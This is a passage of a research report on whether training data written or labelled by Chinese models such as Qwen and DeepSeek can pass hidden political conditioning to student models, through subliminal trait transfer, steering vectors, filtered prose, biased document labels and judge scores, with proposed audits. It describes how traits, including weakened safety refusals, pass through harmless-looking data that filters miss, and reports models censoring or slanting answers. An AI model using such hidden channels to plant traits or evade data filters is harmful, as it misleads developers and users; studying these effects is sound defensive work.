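A filter might have missed some hints, but when the researchers looked for them by hand and with other language models, neither method reliably found the trait. Changing the student model gives better evidence. Numbers written by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano transmitted preferences to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, which should also have been able to learn from any ordinary clue about owls in the numbers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did transmit preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

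The original report says that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in Nature, extends this to base models that are "behaviourally matched". The broader condition could cover models in a family like Qwen, which may behave alike without sharing their starting weights.

Traits can also pass through ordinary prose, which is closer to real training data than number lists are. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained student models on faithful paraphrases of existing text, written by a teacher model that preferred a particular animal. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. For eagles, the increases were 11.1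 and 12.8 points. In principle, a model with Beijing's views could therefore faithfully paraphrase an article critical of Beijing and still move a student towards those views. However, these experiments used the same model as teacher and student, and nobody appears to have tried them with a political trait.

### A small step towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the owl result. If the teacher and student begin with the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about.

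The idea of the proof needs only a little algebra. Let w be the shared starting weights and d the small change that gave the teacher its trait, so that the teacher's weights are w + d. Let f be the model's raw output scores on some input. For a small change in the weights,

f(w + d) ≈ f(w) + J d,

where J is the table of how much each output score changes when each weight changes. The student starts at w, and training reduces the squared distance between its output and the teacher's. One step of size η changes the student's weights by

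s = η Jᵀ [f(w + d) − f(w)] ≈ η JᵀJ d.

Multiplying this step by the teacher's change shows whether the two point the same way:

d · s ≈ η |J d|² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step cannot point away from the teacher's change. If the teacher acquired its trait through a gradient step, the student's step also tends to improve the student's performance on the objective used to train that trait. Training the student on token probabilities instead of raw scores adds a weighting between Jᵀ and J, but this cannot make the result negative either.

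A toy model with two weights, a and b, illustrates how a trait can pass through unrelated data. Suppose the model's preference for owls equals a, and its score for some number equals a + 2b. The teacher and student both start with a and b at 1, so each has a number score of 3. Raising the teacher's a to 1.1 strengthens its preference for owls and also raises its number score to 3.1. Training the student only to match that 3.1, with a step size of 0.1, raises its a to 1.01 and its b to 1.02. Its preference for owls rises slightly, although its training involved only the number. If another model computed the number score as 2b − a, training it to raise that score would lower a and weaken its preference for owls.

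The guarantee doesn't cover the second model. When starting weights differ, the student's J and the teacher's J also differ, so the final product need not be positive. The gap between the two models' outputs also includes every other difference between them, which may outweigh the trait. The theorem gives no reason to expect transfer between unrelated models, but it doesn't prove that such transfer is impossible.

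Even for related models, the theorem covers only a single small training step and doesn't guarantee a minimum effect. Real student models take thousands of steps on a finite sample of filtered text, and may move in a different direction. In the main experiment, the teacher's preference for owls came from a prompt rather than a change to its weights, so the theorem applies only by analogy.

### A vector that another model cannot read

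*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism that would also explain why student models unrelated to the teacher fail to learn its traits. A language model processes text as long lists of internal values, called activations. Adding a fixed list of values, called a steering vector, to the activations can shift the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured the average change that a prompt such as "You love cats" makes to a model's activations, and found that adding this one vector reproduces much of the prompt's effect.

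The student learns a similar vector from the teacher's numbers. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Resetting the trained student along the direction it had learned removed more than half of its trait-related behaviour. The researchers propose that a cat vector makes a model mention cats and also slightly shifts which numbers it tends to write, in ways that have no meaning. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the shifts, and only a student whose internal representations are arranged in the same way can learn the vector from them.

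To test this across models, Blank and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with ten traits, four of them animals and six emotions. They extracted a vector for each trait from each model. They then checked whether adding a model's own vector helped it predict what the other model had written under the corresponding prompt. Their measure was

(L without the vector − L with the vector) / L without the vector,

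where L is the average prediction loss per token. A positive result means that the vector helps. Vectors helped most reliably on text from the model they came from. OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers and made no difference on ordinary prose. By contrast, the vectors helped in every combination of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, which belong to the same family.

This is good evidence that the signal is specific to a model, but it is indirect, because the test did not train an OLMo student on Qwen's numbers. The explanation for the owl experiment is also unsettled. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that students imitate a steering vector if the teacher was steered with one, but not if the teacher was only prompted. It also reports that random noise in the weights of teacher and student multiplied transfer by 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3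 in Llama. It is hard to see why noise would help if the numbers carried an ordinary meaning, so this supports the view that the signal depends on the details of the weights.

### Small models with nothing in common

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) present the strongest challenge to the claim that teacher and student must share a base model. They used small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families, for which researchers can vary the starting weights, the order of the training data and the data itself. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, had them write number sequences, and trained students on the filtered sequences. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did.

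| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
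| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row contains more successes than chance would produce, so shared starting weights, data and architecture are not necessary. They still make a large difference. In Pythia, the median gain among successful runs falls from 35.3 points to less than one when neither the starting weights nor the data order matches. These medians leave out the unsuccessful runs, so the effect across all runs would look weaker still. A few pairs had much larger gains, including one Pythia run that gained 61.1 points despite different starting weights and data order.

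The experimental conditions may explain why other researchers saw no effect. Tang and colleagues searched many training settings for any that worked. They also measured the probability of the animal's name directly, which can reveal a change too small to appear in sampled answers. Their strongest results between Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the students' language ability, which no developer would accept in a product. In OLMo, both the damage and most of the gains were slight.

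Some of the signal was simply how often certain numbers appeared. The researchers kept only the frequencies of the first numbers in the teacher's replies and generated new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new sequences preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. A different model could also learn these frequencies, which may be how a weak preference passes to it.

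The researchers also trained students on the teacher's output probabilities instead of its text. The student wrote continuations of ordinary documents, and the teacher supplied its probability for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. But this method gives the student the teacher's probability for the word "bear" even where the text does not contain it. When the researchers removed animal names from a version of the calculation that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. A student trained on Qwen's probabilities could learn the probability Qwen assigns to "province" after "Taiwan is a", even if the next word in the document is "mountainous". Searching the text would not reveal this. Developers who collect only Qwen's written answers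 are not exposed in this way.

### Ronald Reagan in party-planning advice

Transfer between model families is much stronger when the teacher writes open-ended prose. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemma-3-12B to give brief answers to the 52,000 everyday prompts in Alpaca while feeling positively about Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They removed answers that matched any of about 100 patterns for the chosen subject, such as "Parliament" for the UK. They then had GPT-5.1-mini, which was told what to look for, check each remaining answer three times, and discarded any answer it flagged even once.

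The answers that survived seem dull. One lists "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." as things people forget when they plan a party. Yet after OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was trained on them, with a random tenth of the data left out, it named Reagan in 80 percent of its answers when asked for a favourite of the relevant kind. The rate was 50 percent for the UK and 33 percent for Stalin. Models trained on answers that Gemma gave without the hidden instruction stayed near zero. None of the 11 data-level defences that Draganov and colleagues tested reliably stopped the transfer.

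Whether teacher and student belong to the same model family does not predict these results well. In a further test with 20,000 examples from Gemma-3, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 74 percent, but Gemma-4-12B only 6 percent. For Catholicism, the rates were 12 percent for Qwen, 40 percent for Llama and 38 percent for Gemma-4.

The type of prompt mattered more. A Gemma student trained on 5,000 answers to the most open-ended prompts named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20 percent for the same number of answers to moderately open prompts. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations between wording and subjects from their pretraining text. A model presumably has more room to express those associations when asked for a story than when asked to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit.

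They also found that the share of affected answers mattered more than their number. A set with 2,000 affected answers out of 5,000 was about as effective as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Naseh and colleagues' Taiwan experiment did not settle whether share or number matters more for stock answers. If political slant behaves like the preference for Catholicism, adding text from other teachers would dilute the slant.

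Critics object to calling this effect subliminal. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an earlier forum post about the experiment, concedes that it "isn't strictly subliminal" because the text keeps some associations with its subject. When asked for a colour that expresses joy, the Catholic version of Gemma chose gold, and its metaphor for homework was a thorny crown. The British version compared winter to a grey tweed cloak. One commenter pointed out that tweed is associated with Britain in the real world, so any model might learn from it. A correlation that exists only in one model's weights should pass a trait only to related models.

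Another commenter tested how visible the clues were by giving Claude Opus 4.5 the post with the subject's name removed, along with 1,000 examples from each dataset. Claude identified the UK and New York, guessed Russia for the Stalin data, and missed Catholicism and Reagan. When the researchers asked Claude about three of the datasets without mentioning subliminal learning, it identified one. The critics are therefore right that some clues remain, but they are faint enough that a capable model often misses them.

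Leftover clues do not fully explain the transfer. Draganov and colleagues also generated unfiltered answers by adding a steering vector to a Gemma model, and the sentiment in them was often obvious. These answers transferred the preference less well than the carefully filtered ones, which the researchers found confusing. If overt references were the main cause, the unfiltered answers should have transferred it better.

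For a developer who trains an American model on Qwen's output, the cause of the transfer matters more than its name. If ordinary associations carry the trait, a student model from any family can acquire it, and there is at least something for filters to detect. This explanation would also fit Conmy's result, since many of his prompts were presumably open-ended. The comparison is imperfect because Draganov and colleagues told the teacher to maintain its sentiment throughout, while Qwen receives no such instruction for ordinary requests such as planning a party. It is unknown how much of Qwen's political conditioning affects its everyday prose.

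### Adapters, data and the student's prompt

Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is robust even between copies of the same model. Most experiments train the student through a low-rank adapter, usually called LoRA. The adapter replaces a weight matrix W with

W + (α/r) BA,

where B and A are thin matrices, α controls the size of the change, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can take. In their wolf experiment, the student mentioned wolves 1.0 percent of the time at rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 22.0 percent at rank 256. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

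Transmission also depended on the student's system prompt. At rank 32, the student mentioned wolves 50.4 percent of the time under Qwen's default prompt, which gives the model's name and maker and was also used in training. Without that prompt, the rate was 12.9 percent. For cats and eagles, switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect. With a prompt that called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the rate for wolves reached 97.9 percent. A test that uses a different prompt could easily miss a trait that depends on a word in the original one.

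In *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank*, Feng (2026) argues that the dependence on rank comes mainly from the training settings. Feng found the same rise and fall when using Nief and colleagues' learning rate. With the best rate for each rank, the low ranks that had been weak also worked. High ranks and full training needed more data, and full training took up to a million examples to approach the adapters' results. New examples helped more than repetition. Training twice on 25,800 different examples had a larger effect than training 40 times on 10,000.

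"Artifact" is therefore too strong a word. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, and with plain gradient descent, which had not produced transfer for Blank and colleagues. But because the effect needs so much data, a small test that trains all of a model's weights can miss it. A million examples is realistic for a developer, since DeepSeek's distillation set was nearly as large.

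Sampled answers can also miss an inherited trait. In one of Feng's runs, the student almost never named cats for the first thousand training steps, even though the probability it assigned to the word rose throughout. The sampling settings excluded unlikely words, so the change didn't appear in the answers until it was large. A political test that only counts denials could miss a change in the same way.

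Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, give another reason to distrust a null result: a dataset can carry a trait even when a student trained on it doesn't acquire that trait. Their method searches for the system prompt that makes a dataset most probable. On number sequences from a Qwen teacher, it recovered a prompt naming the correct animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It could also recover the trait from data that hadn't changed a student's preferences. When they changed the training method, for example by updating only the token embeddings, some students that previously hadn't acquired the trait did.

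### Which students are most exposed to Qwen's politics

Subliminal learning depends on the difference between teacher and student. If the same unmodified Qwen model is both, that difference (d in the proof) is zero, and the student gains no new political trait from the teacher's answers. Training a Qwen student on Qwen data is therefore most dangerous when the student has less political conditioning than the teacher.

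The clearest example is a developer who reduces the censorship in a Qwen model and then trains it on mathematics or code generated by the original model. Teacher and student would share nearly all their weights and differ mainly in the censorship, which comes close to the conditions of the theorem, so harmless-looking data could bring some of the censorship back. Many small developers also train with adapters and may keep Qwen's default system prompt, both of which favoured transfer in the wolf experiment. Such pairings may be common because so many new models are built on Qwen.

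A developer who starts from Qwen's base weights and trains on answers from the finished chat model is exposed too. The difference between the two models includes everything Alibaba added in chat training, and the student moves towards all of it at once. The theorem covers only a small step, and this change is much larger, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that traits will transfer. Conmy found that one Qwen base model was already censored, which would make any effect harder to measure.

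Two Qwen models are not necessarily closely related. A teacher with 235 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion cannot have the same starting weights, because their matrices have different sizes. They might still count as behaviourally matched if Alibaba trained them on similar data. Tang and colleagues found transfer between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, which suggests some risk of transfer across generations, but the students in those experiments learned from output probabilities, not text.

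For student models built by Meta, Ai2 or NVIDIA, the kind of text probably matters more. The evidence that traits pass between unrelated models through numbers is weak, and mathematics and code leave little freedom in wording. CTGT's null result with finance problems fits this pattern. Traits are more likely to pass through conversational answers, which NVIDIA has also collected from Qwen.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether political censorship passes subliminally between two related Qwen models. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, which concerns refusals of harmful requests. They used a steering vector to weaken the refusals of a Qwen2.5-7B teacher, had it answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a student, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, on the answers. They trained a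 control student on the unsteered teacher's answers to the same prompts.

At the strongest setting, the teacher gave unsafe responses to 92 percent of a set of harmful requests, up from 4 percent. The student gave unsafe responses to 60 percent, against 6 percent for the control. The share of the change that passed to the student was therefore

(60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61.

In Llama-2-7B the highest share was 0.32, and almost nothing passed to the student until the teacher had largely stopped refusing. In both pairs, the teacher and student were copies of the same model, so the experiment does not show what an unrelated student would learn.

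Konig and colleagues' result makes it plausible that Qwen's habit of refusing political questions could also pass through harmless text. However, their experiment tested whether a student loses refusals, and censorship would require it to gain them. They also did not include a control with a random steering direction, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the teacher in general. Denials could also behave differently from refusals. Blank and colleagues found that a trait passes subliminally only if one steering vector can produce it, and a general reluctance to discuss politics might meet that condition more easily than separate false beliefs about Liu Xiaobo and the Hong Kong protests.

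A direct test would start with a Qwen model whose censorship has been reduced. One copy would train on mathematics written by the original Qwen model, and another on mathematics written by the reduced-censorship model. Researchers would then ask both copies Casademunt and colleagues' 90 questions under several system prompts and record token probabilities. If the first copy denied more facts than the second, only the mathematics could have caused the difference.

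The questions should also cover subjects that the teacher is not known to censor. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on output from teachers that had a favourite colour, city or animal and shared the students' base model. In 75.3 percent of 900 comparisons, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite, and it was often closely related to that favourite. For example, students of a teacher that liked emerald shifted more towards green than towards emerald. A student of Qwen might similarly change little on Tiananmen but more on the Communist Party, or on governments in general.

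## Qwen as document labeller and the loss of sensitive text

In the experiments so far, the student model trained on words or probabilities that another model produced. An annotator model affects only which existing documents the student trains on. If it mishandles pages about Tiananmen or Xinjiang, they may be left out of the student's training data.

Nobody seems to have published an audit of the documents that a Chinese annotator model rejected. The case for concern is therefore based on how labelling pipelines work and on a few experiments with related tasks.

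### Twelve labels for 23.6 billion pages

Essential AI, a San Francisco company, released the Essential-Web dataset in June 2025. It holds 23.6 billion English web pages, or 24 trillion tokens, from the public archive Common Crawl. Every page has labels in twelve categories, including its subject, page type, depth of reasoning and technical correctness (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, *Essential-Web v1.0*, 2025). A developer can assemble a training set with a short database query, such as one for all medical pages labelled "Highly Correct".

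To choose a labeller, Essential AI compared DeepSeek-V3 with several sizes of Qwen2.5. It measured how well each agreed with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a variant of Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the share of pages on which two annotators agree and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. On a random sample of pages, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.80, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 0.74 and the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 0.70. Essential AI chose the 32-billion-parameter Qwen because DeepSeek-V3 was much slower to run.

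That model labelled 104.6 million pages. At its measured speed, labelling all 23.6 billion would have taken about 4.7 million GPU hours. Essential AI instead fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on a sample of the labels. The small model, which outputs a short list of numeric codes for each page, labelled the whole corpus in about 90,000 GPU hours. Its agreement with GPT-4o and Claude was zero before fine-tuning and averaged 0.71 afterwards, so nearly everything it learned about the labels came from the larger Qwen model.

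Sometimes a model's output does not follow the required format and the software cannot read it. *Essential-Web v1.0* treats such an output as an empty label. It calls these failures negligible for capable models and more frequent for small ones, but gives no count and does not explain what happened to the failed records.

Labelling removes no pages from Essential-Web, so a developer would lose the nurse's Hong Kong memoir from the earlier example only by running a query that excludes it. Essential AI's own filters for mathematics, code, medicine and science all require certain labels, so a page with no labels fails every one. Most of these filters would exclude a page about Tiananmen anyway because of its subject. Political losses are more likely in medicine. The medical filter accepts only pages labelled highly or exceptionally correct, so a politically biased label could exclude an academic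 article about the origins of Covid-19 or transplants from executed prisoners.

### How a page can disappear

The simplest failure is a refusal. The annotator returns an apology instead of a code, and the software logs an error and moves on to the next page. If the pipeline keeps only labelled pages, it drops the refused page from the dataset.

A hosted model can also fail before it produces anything. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese, through DeepSeek's API, to comment on 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. Four requests returned the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight returned an empty reply. None of the 20 control topics failed. For another 72 topics, R1's reasoning mentioned the topic but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. An annotator that did the same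 might reason about a page and then give no usable label.

The 12 outright failures amount to 1.9 percent, a low rate for a list of censored topics. But each prompt named its topic in only a few words, and a full article on the same topic would contain much more text that could trigger a filter. Essential AI avoided this risk by running Qwen on its own hardware. A hosted model can be much stricter than the same model run from downloaded weights, as Naseh and colleagues found when they tried QwQ-32B on its official chat website.

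A low score is harder to notice than an error because the output looks normal. The risk probably depends on what the label measures. An annotator can file a page about 1989 under history without judging whether it is accurate. Labelling technical correctness requires that judgement, which is close to asking the model what happened. Qwen3 models sometimes deny documented facts when asked directly, so a similar model might label an accurate account of the killings "Partially Correct". Technical correctness was also the category in which Qwen2.5-32B agreed least with GPT-4o and Claude, with a kappa of 0.52 on the random sample, so a few politically slanted labels would not stand out among the many ordinary disagreements.

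Some pipelines also use a model to remove toxic text. A model without political conditioning might still label an account of soldiers firing on a crowd as toxic because it is violent, so a false toxicity label is evidence of conditioning only if the same model accepts similar accounts of massacres elsewhere. Essential-Web's twelve categories do not include toxicity.

A small classifier trained on these labels could spread the errors or reduce them. In Essential AI's pipeline, a program extracted the codes from the larger model's answers to make training data. A refusal has no codes to extract, so it presumably never became a training example. The small classifier then labelled every page, including those on which the larger model might have failed. Refusals by the larger model would therefore remove some training examples but no pages from the corpus.

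If the larger model consistently marked pages about Xinjiang as less correct, the small classifier could learn that pattern and apply it to billions of pages. It may not learn less consistent errors. On technical correctness, the small classifier reached a kappa of 0.72 on the random sample, well above the larger model's 0.52, which suggests that it learned the general pattern of the labels without copying all of the larger model's mistakes.

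### Four hundred pages in a million

Suppose that a developer labels a million documents, of which 1,000 concern sensitive Chinese subjects. The annotator fails on 40 percent of the sensitive documents and 0.1 percent of the others. If s is the sensitive share, p the failure rate on sensitive documents and q the failure rate on the rest, the total failure rate is

sp + (1 − s)q = 0.001 × 0.4 + 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0014.

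The table compares this case with an annotator that treats all documents alike, and with one that fails on 1.9 percent of sensitive documents, the rate in Qiu and colleagues' test.

| Failure rate on sensitive documents | Total failures | Total failure rate | Sensitive documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.10% | 1 |
| 1.9% | 1,018 | 0.10% | 19 |
| 40% | 1,399 | 0.14% | 400 |

An engineer who saw the failure rate rise from 0.10 to 0.14 percent would have little reason to investigate, even if the rise came from losing 400 of 1,000 sensitive documents. This 40 percent loss rate is hypothetical, and the true rate for Qwen could be close to zero.

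This kind of loss is easy to find if the developer keeps the failed records. In the 40 percent case, sensitive documents make up 0.1 percent of the corpus but 29 percent of the failures, so a person who read 50 failed records at random would find about 14 of them. A random sample of the whole corpus is much less useful. At the same sensitive share, Essential AI's random sample of 2,017 pages would contain about two sensitive pages, and the average agreement would hardly have changed even if Qwen had mislabelled both.

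Reading the rejected documents is a less effective way to find lost sensitive text when the cause is low scores rather than errors. A quality filter might keep only the top 10 percent of documents, as the one used for the web corpus DCLM-baseline did. From one million documents, 1,000 of them sensitive, it would normally keep about 100 of the sensitive ones. If slanted scores cut that to 60 and the cut-off score stayed the same, the number of rejected documents would rise from 900,000 to 900,040. Sensitive documents would still be only about 0.1 percent of them, and none would have an error message attached.

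The effect on the student model would depend on how many pages cover the subject. The 600 surviving pages about Tiananmen would probably repeat most of the facts in the missing 400. But a local protest, such as the one over lead poisoning in Jiangsu in Pan and Xu's questions, may have only a handful of pages, and all of them could be lost if the subject causes the failure. If official accounts pass the annotator more easily than critical ones, the student would learn mostly from the official version, much as if a state had censored the text before the crawler collected it.

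### A judge that prefers the vaguer answer

A judge model affects training differently from an annotator because it compares answers to the same prompt. When a judge's scores guide reinforcement learning, the developer often also penalises the student for moving too far from its starting behaviour. The ideal result of that training is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β),

where π₀(y) is the probability that the student originally gave answer y, r(y) is the judge's score, π(y) is the new probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

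In the Victoria Park example, the judge gave 0.4 to the answer that mentioned 1989 and 0.7 to the vaguer one that did not. With β at 0.1, the difference of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the vaguer answer by e³, or about 20. A student that originally gave the vaguer answer 20 percent of the time would end up giving it 83 percent of the time. Real training usually stops short of this ideal, so the shift would be smaller, but the example shows that a modest preference in the judge can greatly change how the student answers.

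When a judge compares two answers, only the difference between their scores matters. Taking 0.3 off both would not change the result, so a judge can score a whole subject harshly without doing damage, provided that it doesn't favour the evasive answers. An annotator that took 0.3 off every page about Hong Kong, however, could push them all below the cut-off. If the judge refuses to score a prompt, the student usually learns nothing from that prompt and keeps its earlier behaviour.

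NVIDIA apparently built its judge model for Nemotron 3 Super from Qwen3, but trained it further, which may have changed how it scores political answers. There seems to be no published test of whether it favours evasive answers. A researcher could write pairs of answers about political events in China, matched in length and style but with the central fact in only one, and have the judge score both. Repeating the test with events in other countries would show whether any preference for the vaguer answer was specific to China.

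### Whether refusal predicts mislabelling

A model that refuses to answer questions about a subject may still be able to label documents about it. The best evidence comes from R1, which Naseh and colleagues also tested on summarisation and translation. They used 55 English Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects and their collection of China Digital Times articles, which GPT-4o had translated into English. R1 showed no sign of censorship in either task, even though it censored nearly all direct questions on most of these subjects. Naseh and colleagues concluded that questions are more likely than other tasks to trigger its censorship.

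This suggests that refusal rates on questions overstate how often an annotator would refuse to label a page. The result is weaker evidence about low scores. Naseh and colleagues do not describe comparing each summary with its source, so they could have missed a summary that left out a death toll. They also did not ask R1 to rate or classify anything. A correctness label requires the model to judge whether a page's content is true, while a summary only has to report it.

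*Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (Chen, 2025) tests Chinese models as writers of political text rather than as labellers. Chen put 300 political prompts to six models, three of them from DeepSeek, and had small classifiers rate the answers for ideology, sentiment, relevance and objectivity. The main classifier was a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa.

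The study inadvertently shows how dropping failed outputs can change a result. DeepSeek Chat answered only 12.7 percent of the prompts, or about 38, while R1 answered 99.3 percent. Chen excluded refusals and API errors from the overall bias score, which was 0.262 for DeepSeek Chat and 0.359 for R1. DeepSeek Chat may look less biased partly because its average omits the prompts most likely to draw slanted answers. The API probably accounts for much of the low response rate, since DeepSeek-V3 answered most of the much more sensitive prompts in Naseh and colleagues' test.

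No study seems to have tested Qwen or DeepSeek as labellers of political text. Essential AI's comparison shows that their labels for ordinary web pages largely agree with those of GPT-4o and Claude. Labels for the subject and page type of a sensitive document would probably agree too, but agreement is more doubtful for ratings of its accuracy or quality.

### Testing two annotators on the same pages

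An outside researcher could begin with the labels that Essential AI has already published. *Essential-Web v1.0* includes a measure called domain recall:

recall = trusted pages that the filter keeps / all trusted pages.

Essential AI chose 42 mathematics websites by hand and found that a filter based on Qwen2.5-32B's subject labels kept 98.0 percent of their pages. The same method would work with Human Rights Watch reports, which the crawl presumably contains. The organization's reports on China and on other countries are written in much the same style, so lower correctness ratings for the China reports would be a warning sign. A researcher could check this without running any model.

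A difference could still have an innocent cause, such as more pages that were badly extracted among the China reports. A paired-annotator test would help rule this out. It would give the same documents to Qwen and to a model from outside China, such as Llama. Half of the documents would concern sensitive Chinese subjects, and half would be controls on comparable events in other countries, matched for length and type. All the documents should come from the crawl before any model has filtered it. Both models should see the same excerpt of each document. Essential AI shortened pages of more than 30,000 characters to the beginning, the end and a random part of the middle, and a different random part could change the label.

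The researcher would save every raw output, including errors, and set each annotator's cut-off so that both keep the same share of ordinary pages. The loss that is specific to sensitive Chinese subjects is then

(R_s − Q_s) − (R_c − Q_c),

where R and Q are the shares that the reference model and Qwen keep, s marks the sensitive documents and c the controls. Suppose that the reference model keeps 30 percent of both groups, while Qwen keeps 21 percent of the sensitive documents and 28 percent of the controls. The loss is 9 − 2, or 7 percentage points. With 1,000 documents in each group and disagreement on about a fifth of them, the standard error would be roughly 2 points, so the test could detect a loss of that size.

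The reference model may also have biases, so a second one would help, and people should read the documents on which the annotators disagree. Human labels are imperfect too. When six people labelled pages for Essential AI, each agreed more with the language models than with the other people. But when Qwen marks an accurate page as flawed, a reader can check the disputed facts, which is easier than assigning a quality score from scratch.

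The researcher could also train a small classifier on each annotator's labels and run both classifiers on the same documents. If the classifiers differed less than the annotators did, the training step would have removed some of the slant. If they differed as much or more, the slant could spread to every page the classifier labels.

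## Measuring slant in text that a model does not refuse to write

When a Chinese model writes training text, its political conditioning may appear in otherwise ordinary prose, which a count of refusals would not detect. For example, an account of the 1989 protests could leave out the deaths, say that the army "restored order", present the shooting as a claim from "Western media reports", or spend four paragraphs on economic reform and one on the protests.

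Measuring slant matters more in training data than in a chatbot because developers can easily find and delete refusals. Suppose a teacher model receives 1,000 questions about China, refuses 300, slants 200 and answers 500 fairly. Developers can remove the 300 refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot discuss". Slanted answers then make up 29 percent of the remaining data instead of 20 percent, and the dataset passes any check that only counts refusals.

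Newer Qwen models may also refuse less and slant more. For *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed politically sensitive photographs to nine models that can describe images, and scored refusal and pro-government framing separately. Across four generations of Qwen, refusals fell while pro-government framing increased. The four models also differ in size, and the newest has a different architecture, so a change in political training is not the only possible cause. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) found the same pattern in text. In one model family, presumably Qwen, refusals fell from 25 percent to zero over three generations, while a score for Communist Party narratives rose to its highest level.

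### Reasoning traces as a reference

To find an omission, a researcher needs some idea of what the text should have contained. Qiu and colleagues, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 censored topics, used the model's own reasoning as the reference. Their relevance score is the number of words from the topic in the final answer divided by the number in the reasoning trace. The sensitive topics scored lower than the control topics, and the 72 answers that dropped every keyword scored zero.

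Keywords are a crude measure, because an answer can repeat "Hong Kong protests" and still praise the police throughout. Qiu and colleagues therefore also gave each R1 trace to DeepSeek-V3 as a new prompt, and treated V3's output as the answer R1 should have given. Among the broader themes, "government" was less frequent in R1's answer than in V3's for 77 topics and more frequent for 29. "Innovation" was less frequent in R1's answer for 17 topics and more frequent for 49. They interpret this as suppression of language about institutions, combined with traces of propaganda, because "innovation" is among the 500 most common words in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper.

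However, V3 may often have been giving feedback on the reasoning trace rather than answering. Its prompt was a page of reasoning, and the words that R1 most often "left out" include "comment", "suggestion", "objective" and "improve", which a reviewer would use about somebody else's draft. Word counts for the control topics could have revealed this, but the published counts do not include them.

The method also misses any slant that the trace and the answer share. R1's answers on historical topics closely matched the expected ones, although about a quarter of those topics triggered censorship. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning itself may have strayed from the question. The 72 answers with no topic words are better evidence of omission than the word counts are.

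### Slant on subjects outside politics

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias*, looked for slant in text that a filter for political topics would miss. They had OpenAI's o3-mini turn each of 1,200 Chinese-language news stories into a general question with no names, places or dates. For example, a story about layoffs at a factory could become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. R1 and o3-mini-high answered every question in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English, producing 7,200 answers. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 3 on five signs of Chinese state propaganda and flagged it if any score was above zero. It also flagged negative framing of the United States.

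| Share of answers flagged | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, propaganda | 6.83% | 2.42% | 0.08% |
| o3-mini-high, propaganda | 4.83% | 1.58% | 0.17% |
| R1, anti-American | 5.00% | 2.42% | 0.42% |
| o3-mini-high, anti-American | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o flagged only one of R1's 1,200 English answers to general questions as propaganda, which is reassuring for a developer who uses R1 to write such answers. In Simplified Chinese, the slant extended to harmless subjects. GPT-4o flagged 7.4 percent of R1's answers on culture and 8.3 percent of those on tourism.

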